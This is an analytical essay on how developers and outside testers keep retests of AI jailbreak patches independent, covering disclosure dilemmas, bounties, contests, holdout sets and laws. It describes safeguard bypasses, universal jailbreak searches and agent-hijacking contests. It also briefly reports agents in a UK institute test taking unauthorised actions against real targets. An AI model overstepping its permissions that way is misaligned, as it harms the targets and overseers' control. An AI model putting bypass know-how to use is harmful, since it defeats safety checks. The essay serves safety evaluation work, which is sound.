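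A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's own tests showed that this model could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration. The user may therefore still get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop it. This does no harm if the bypass really was minor, but it means the block rate measures access to Fable 5 and is weak evidence of whether the user gets the output.

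The outside evidence comes from CAISI, whose researchers, Anthropic writes, tested both the old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's wording, not a quotation from CAISI, and it includes no attack types, hours or success rates. Because it applies equally to the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed, it doesn't show how much the patch improved them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post quoted by CyberScoop that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but the quoted remark includes no test results.

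CAISI does not depend on Anthropic for pay, so its test had more institutional independence than the company's own. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls and was deciding whether to lift them. CAISI therefore had its own stake in the result, which could have favored either outcome. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether CAISI replayed Amazon's technique, varied it or used its own attacks, so the other three kinds of independence can't be judged from it.

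### Anthropic's commitment to share new safeguards

When it restored the models, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards so that officials could test both before release. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response "so they can be independently tested". It also opened a programme through which any security researcher can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

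The second promise covers the retest after a patch, the step that failed for GPT-5.5. It does not require Anthropic to wait for the test before deploying the patch, or require either party to publish the result. If officials tested a patch and announced only that it was strong, the public would know as little about the patch as it does about Fable 5.

The promise also doesn't cover every outside tester. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic later withheld a new model from the UK institute before release. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after agents in the institute's tests, most of them running Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions against real targets. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards for those tests. Anthropic had a safety reason for the pause,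 but pausing also removes testers who might have found further flaws.

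## How developers and outside testers keep a retest independent

An outside tester who breaks a system has to decide how much to tell the developer. A full report gives the developer the best chance of fixing the weakness, but it leaves the tester with little material that the developer hasn't seen. The dilemma has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can fix a weakness only if the tester reports it in detail.
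2. A developer that has the details can train on them.
3. Attacks that the developer has trained on no longer test the patch independently.
4. So a tester can't use the same finding both to get a weakness fixed and to test the fix independently.

A developer doesn't always need full details of the attacks to fix a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A tester with 40 working prompts might then report five and keep the rest for the retest. But to close a gap in a product's configuration, like those the UK institute reported in ChatGPT Agent, engineers may need the complete record of one attack, and extra examples wouldn't help.

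A developer does not have to train on what it receives from a tester, and SecureBio's terms forbid developers to train on any part of its evaluations. But a tester has trouble checking whether a developer complied, and the developer may learn the attacks even if the tester never reports them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outsiders usually reach a proprietary model through the developer's own interface, where the developer can record every question. They say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully held-out ones.

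How much independence a retest loses depends on what the tester reported. Once a tester reports a prompt, that prompt loses its case independence. If the tester describes the technique, the whole attack family may lose its method independence. A tester whose findings shaped the patch has no tester independence in the retest, however little they reported.

Bucknall and colleagues describe this kind of conflict as an overlap between two sets of information. A privacy problem arises when the information the evaluator wants to keep private overlaps with what the developer needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if the developer's secrets also overlap with what the evaluator needs. Retests often have both overlaps, because the developer wants to see the attack and the tester wants to see how the filters work.

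### What a tester can keep back

The simplest compromise is for the tester to report the weakness with some working prompts and keep others for the retest. Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow patch blocks every reported prompt and 90% of similar ones. If the tester kept back *h* prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9^*h*. That chance is 65% with 10 prompts, 88% with 20 and 95% with 29. The prompts kept back must have worked reliably on the unpatched system.

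Withholding some prompts from the report protects only case independence, because the withheld prompts come from the same people and the same family as the reported ones. It does no harm if the patch is general, since the patch blocks the withheld prompts too. If the patch is narrow, they may keep working until the retest exposes them, whereas the developer would have blocked them at once after a full report. The tester then has to give the developer the prompts that still work and find new ones for the next round.

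A withheld flaw may also get less attention than it deserves. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easy it is to find. That score is reasonable for today's danger, but someone else could still find the same technique. Under the draft, reviewers can raise the final rating above the sum of the scores but can't lower it below that sum.

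A tester may report an attack to the developer at once but delay publishing it. In cybersecurity this usually meant an embargo of a few months, during which the researcher could still warn other affected companies. The delay keeps the attack away from criminals and out of public training data. AISI summarises a Canadian government paper that recommends "selective disclosure" for both reasons. An embargo does not make a retest more independent of the developer that received the report, but it can preserve the attack as a test of other companies' models.

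The tester may instead wait until after a final test to tell the developer about a hole. This preserves case and method independence but leaves the hole open the whole time. A better measurement seems unlikely to justify that for a jailbreak that yields help with chemical weapons.

Reserving an entire attack family for the final test has the same drawback on a larger scale, but the developer would learn more from it than from withheld examples. For instance, a tester who had withheld only some of AutoRed's prompts would have missed how often ReNeLLM's attacks still worked after the patch.

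A developer can get much of the benefit of an independent retest by using one team's findings for the patch and reserving a second team for the retest. The second team hasn't started work, so it isn't withholding any known flaws. This protects tester independence, and method independence too if the second team attacks differently. The drawback is that flaws the second team would have found early stay in the system longer. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra partly on prompts from a held-out automated attacker.

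### Keeping the test apart from the training

The equivalent practice within a company is to divide findings into one pool for patching and another for testing. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports testing the model's refusals in biology on prompts from held-out synthetic data, red-teaming and real use. On the most severe requests, the share of safe responses fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests answered without needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. The lower safety score is some evidence that the separation worked, because a fall would be surprising if OpenAI had trained heavily on the test prompts.

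Separate pools give case independence but don't guarantee method independence, since the same red team or generator may fill both. They also work only if staff keep them apart. OpenAI's test of its monitoring system included conversations that its investigators wanted to be sure the system would catch. Engineers have a reason to tune a monitor on such conversations, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept these conversations out of the monitor's training. The system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

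A developer needs a record of what entered training to show that the pools stayed separate. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate why with GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looked impressive to people who didn't know that the training data might have included many animals drawn in TikZ. A refusal can mislead in the same way if readers don't know whether the model trained on similar attacks. The record should also list any attacks the developer used to choose between versions, as in the ReSI experiment.

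Outside testers can do some checks for leaks themselves. SecureBio marks its evaluations with canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that make a leaked copy easy to find. It also looks for tasks that have become public. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. These checks are better at catching copies than paraphrases. A canary string in DeepMind's original injections, for example, might not have survived their expansion into thousands of new ones.

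A frozen version adds none of the four kinds of independence, but without one the retest may not apply to the product people use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could show evaluators one version and sell another, since the safest version may not be the most commercially useful. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the developer built it. The evaluator could then name the version tested, and users could see whether they have the same one. The identifier would have to cover the filters and settings as well as the weights, since the UK institute's check of GPT-5.5 failed because of a configuration issue.

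Freezing a system's safeguards for a retest conflicts with fixing flaws quickly. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI kept changing the policies and safeguards in response to their findings. It published the system card 36 days later, on 9 July. If safeguards change until shortly before launch, most of the testing covers versions that nobody will use. A developer that wants an outside retest of the final version has to stop patching until the retest is done, and if a flaw is found during that time, the developer has to either delay the fix or restart the test.

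### An attacker built by the defender

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about a month on 1,000 of them. The searches used optimisation, reinforcement learning and extra computation during the attack. OpenAI also committed to running automated attackers continuously after launch.

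Continuous in-house attack avoids the disclosure dilemma because the company has no reason to withhold findings from itself. The company can patch each finding immediately and catch updates that reopen old holes. But the attacker never has institutional independence, and if every finding goes into a patch, it has no tester independence after the first round either.

The company could build a second attacker from a different base model, without showing it the earlier findings. That would meet the definition of tester independence, but the two attackers might still tend to use the same attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it was to broaden even one attacker at OpenAI. Varied goals made its prompts more diverse by the usual measures, but it still relied on a fairly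 small set of tactics. Its attacks became considerably more varied when the researchers had it make a series of attempts and rewarded it for succeeding in ways that differed from its earlier ones in style, not just in subject. This variety helps the patch as well as the test, but it doesn't make the attacker independent of its own findings.

The testing of GPT-5.6 allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks and outside testers. The UK institute kept finding universal jailbreaks up to launch, so 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching had not led OpenAI to fix the weaknesses that a skilled outside team would find. This doesn't show that people are better attackers than machines, because the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI doesn't report whether its automated attackers could. The two may also have defined success differently, since OpenAI's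 search counted a task as solved only if the jailbreak kept working through hundreds of tool calls.

OpenAI doesn't present in-house attackers as a replacement for outside ones. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that such assessments may add "methodological independence". For GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI asked its four private testers to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. An attack had to work on several examples to qualify, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and that needing a new jailbreak at every step would make the attack laborious and the model's work worse. This was a sensible use of five weeks, but it narrows what different testers can contribute. A similar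 focus may be why testers missed the Fable 5 bypass.

OpenAI could have kept some of these long-standing partners for the patching rounds and hired a new organisation for the final test. The final tester would then have been more independent but less familiar with OpenAI's policies and safeguards. The GPT-5.6 results can't show which choice is better, because the institute that kept finding jailbreaks was also a returning tester.

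### Open contests and bounties

A public contest brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run one called the Arena since September 2024. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that its top performer was at one time a lawyer from Melbourne. On 20 October 2026 the company opened a redesigned Arena with its largest competition so far, in which participants try to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents will read. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

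New scenarios and freshly written attacks give such a contest considerable case independence. Tester independence is less certain because Gray Swan also tests models privately for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, and it invites the Arena's best performers to join its real-world testing work. The same person could therefore supply findings for a patch and later attack the patched model in public. A developer that wants to cite the contest as an independent retest would have to compare the two lists of participants. Method independence is also uncertain because about 15,000 people have joined the contest's Discord channel, where a successful trick can spread. Institutional independence is limited because the companies whose models are tested pay for the prizes.

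The contest that CAISI helped to analyse showed that contests work for finding failures. They are less reliable for measuring whether a patch helped, because the participants change from one contest to the next. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that clever attackers could usually break even the better-defended models of 2024 within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, but attacking an agent also takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Fewer successful attacks in 2026 could therefore reflect better safeguards, fewer capable attackers or both. Gray Swan could separate these explanations as Redwood did, by having the same people attack an older model and its patched successor.

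Another weakness of bounties run by developers is that the developer decides what counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies grade jailbreaks against unpublished criteria and have an incentive to understate how serious the jailbreaks are. They propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers, which gives him relevant experience but also a stake in the matter.

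An outside judge would help for the same reason. AISI has judged a Gray Swan contest. According to Professional Security, it drew on that work when it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes covering safeguard bypasses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both agencies broadly welcomed the idea of crowdsourcing the search for bypasses. A government judge makes the verdict more independent, though the sponsors still choose which models to enter.

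### Private tests and inside access

SecureBio deals with the dilemma by limiting what it tells developers about its private evaluations. It doesn't share solutions or scoring information, and it reports only summary statistics so that developers can't find and train for particular tasks. It also keeps an unshared holdout set and regularly compares a model's results on it with those on the shared tasks. A model that did much better on the shared tasks would probably have learned from them. SecureBio's statement of practices includes no results from these comparisons, so readers can't tell whether SecureBio has ever caught a developer this way.

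These rules give strong case independence but make the report less useful. A developer that learns only that its safeguards refused 83% of dangerous requests doesn't know which requests got through, so it doesn't know what to fix. SecureBio's approach therefore suits the final test better than the rounds of attack and repair before it.

Testers also need the developer to give them access to the system. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for another without the safety filters or safety training. Bucknall and colleagues explain that with both versions, an evaluator can measure what the safeguards add. For a retest, the equivalent is access to the system before and after the patch. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that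 developers have reportedly restricted access and demanded results on very short deadlines.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company with privileges like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues write that disputes over publishing findings are already threatening these evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of the contract terms such work needs, warns that a developer with too much control over access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. Very restrictive terms could also stop evaluators from following up on something unexpected.

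Embedding an evaluator with the developer could make retests better informed, because an evaluator who sees how engineers made a patch is well placed to look for a way around it. But drafting the new attacks on the developer's computers would put the independence of the test cases at risk, so the evaluator would need somewhere to work that the developer can't see.

### The right to retest and to publish

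Reporting a flaw doesn't give the tester any right to check the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without FAR.AI's contacts can do worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

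Government testers are in a stronger position but still depend on the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A useful right to retest would specify in advance which version testers get, how long they have to test it, and whether release waits for the result. The institute had no such assurance for GPT-5.5, or at least none that delayed the launch.

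A tester who can repeat the attack may still not be free to report the result. Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's restriction covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Under such terms, a participant who discovered that a patch had failed could tell the developer but not the public. The developer would therefore control the evidence about its own fix, even if the participant were otherwise independent.

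Anthropic runs a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Participants are unpaid and sign no confidentiality agreement. They may warn other companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ because of outside pressure after the government forced Fable 5 offline, not because the dangers differ.

They recommend agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. This arrangement suits retests because the public learns whether the patch worked, while the attacks stay unpublished and so remain more useful for testing other models.

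Another of their proposals, that companies routinely share jailbreak data and a central clearinghouse host datasets for training filters, would be worse for independence. It would probably make many systems safer, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. But after several developers have trained on the same collection, an outside tester who uses those attack families would have no method independence at any of them. The clearinghouse could withhold some attacks from each family, but that would leave flaws open at several companies instead of one.

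The clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, coordinate fixes and publish figures such as how long each company took to fix its flaws. Its stated functions do not include retesting, though those times mean little unless someone has checked the fixes. It is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and relies on developers choosing to take part.

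### Standards and laws

AEF-1, written by members of the AI Evaluator Forum, is the nearest thing to an independence standard for evaluators, and SecureBio follows it. It covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the handling of sensitive information. Under it, SecureBio refuses payment that depends on its results, though it asks some companies to cover its costs. Developers may point out confidential business information in its reports before publication but may not remove unfavourable findings. These rules chiefly protect institutional independence. SecureBio uses holdout sets and canary strings in addition to the standard. The standard is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues' worry about evaluators who hope for repeat business still applies.

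The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the UK and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to keep questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, so it gives no guidance on checking a patch against an attacker.

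Several laws and codes now deal with independent evaluation. The American entries below follow Kalkar and colleagues.

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; developers may show compliance in other ways | Has signatories use independent external evaluators, with two exemptions |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations |
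| Illinois SB 315 | Became law July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Lets the state designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but obliges no developer to use one |
| FRONTIER AI Act, US Congress | Introduced July 2026, not law | As introduced, would require an assessment by a licensed organisation every six months |

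Yearly or half-yearly assessments are too infrequent when developers change safeguards within days. A developer could patch a serious flaw the week after an audit and wait months for an outsider to review the fix. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. Few developers could comply with a law that required this for every filter change, so the law would have to specify which patches are important enough to need an outside retest.

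None of these rules specifies who should pay. Kalkar and colleagues discuss separating companies from their evaluators by passing the payment through a fund. That would protect institutional independence better than a direct contract, as long as the companies don't control the fund, but it would not affect the other three kinds of independence.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes furthest among the measures already in effect. The European Commission can enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from outside evaluation. One applies if a developer's model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, a judgement based partly on benchmark results. Such results are a weak basis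 for skipping an adversarial test, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but a publicly known jailbreak still worked on it. The other exemption applies if the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator, which will be easier to claim if the pool of capable testers keeps shrinking as Fredrikson describes.
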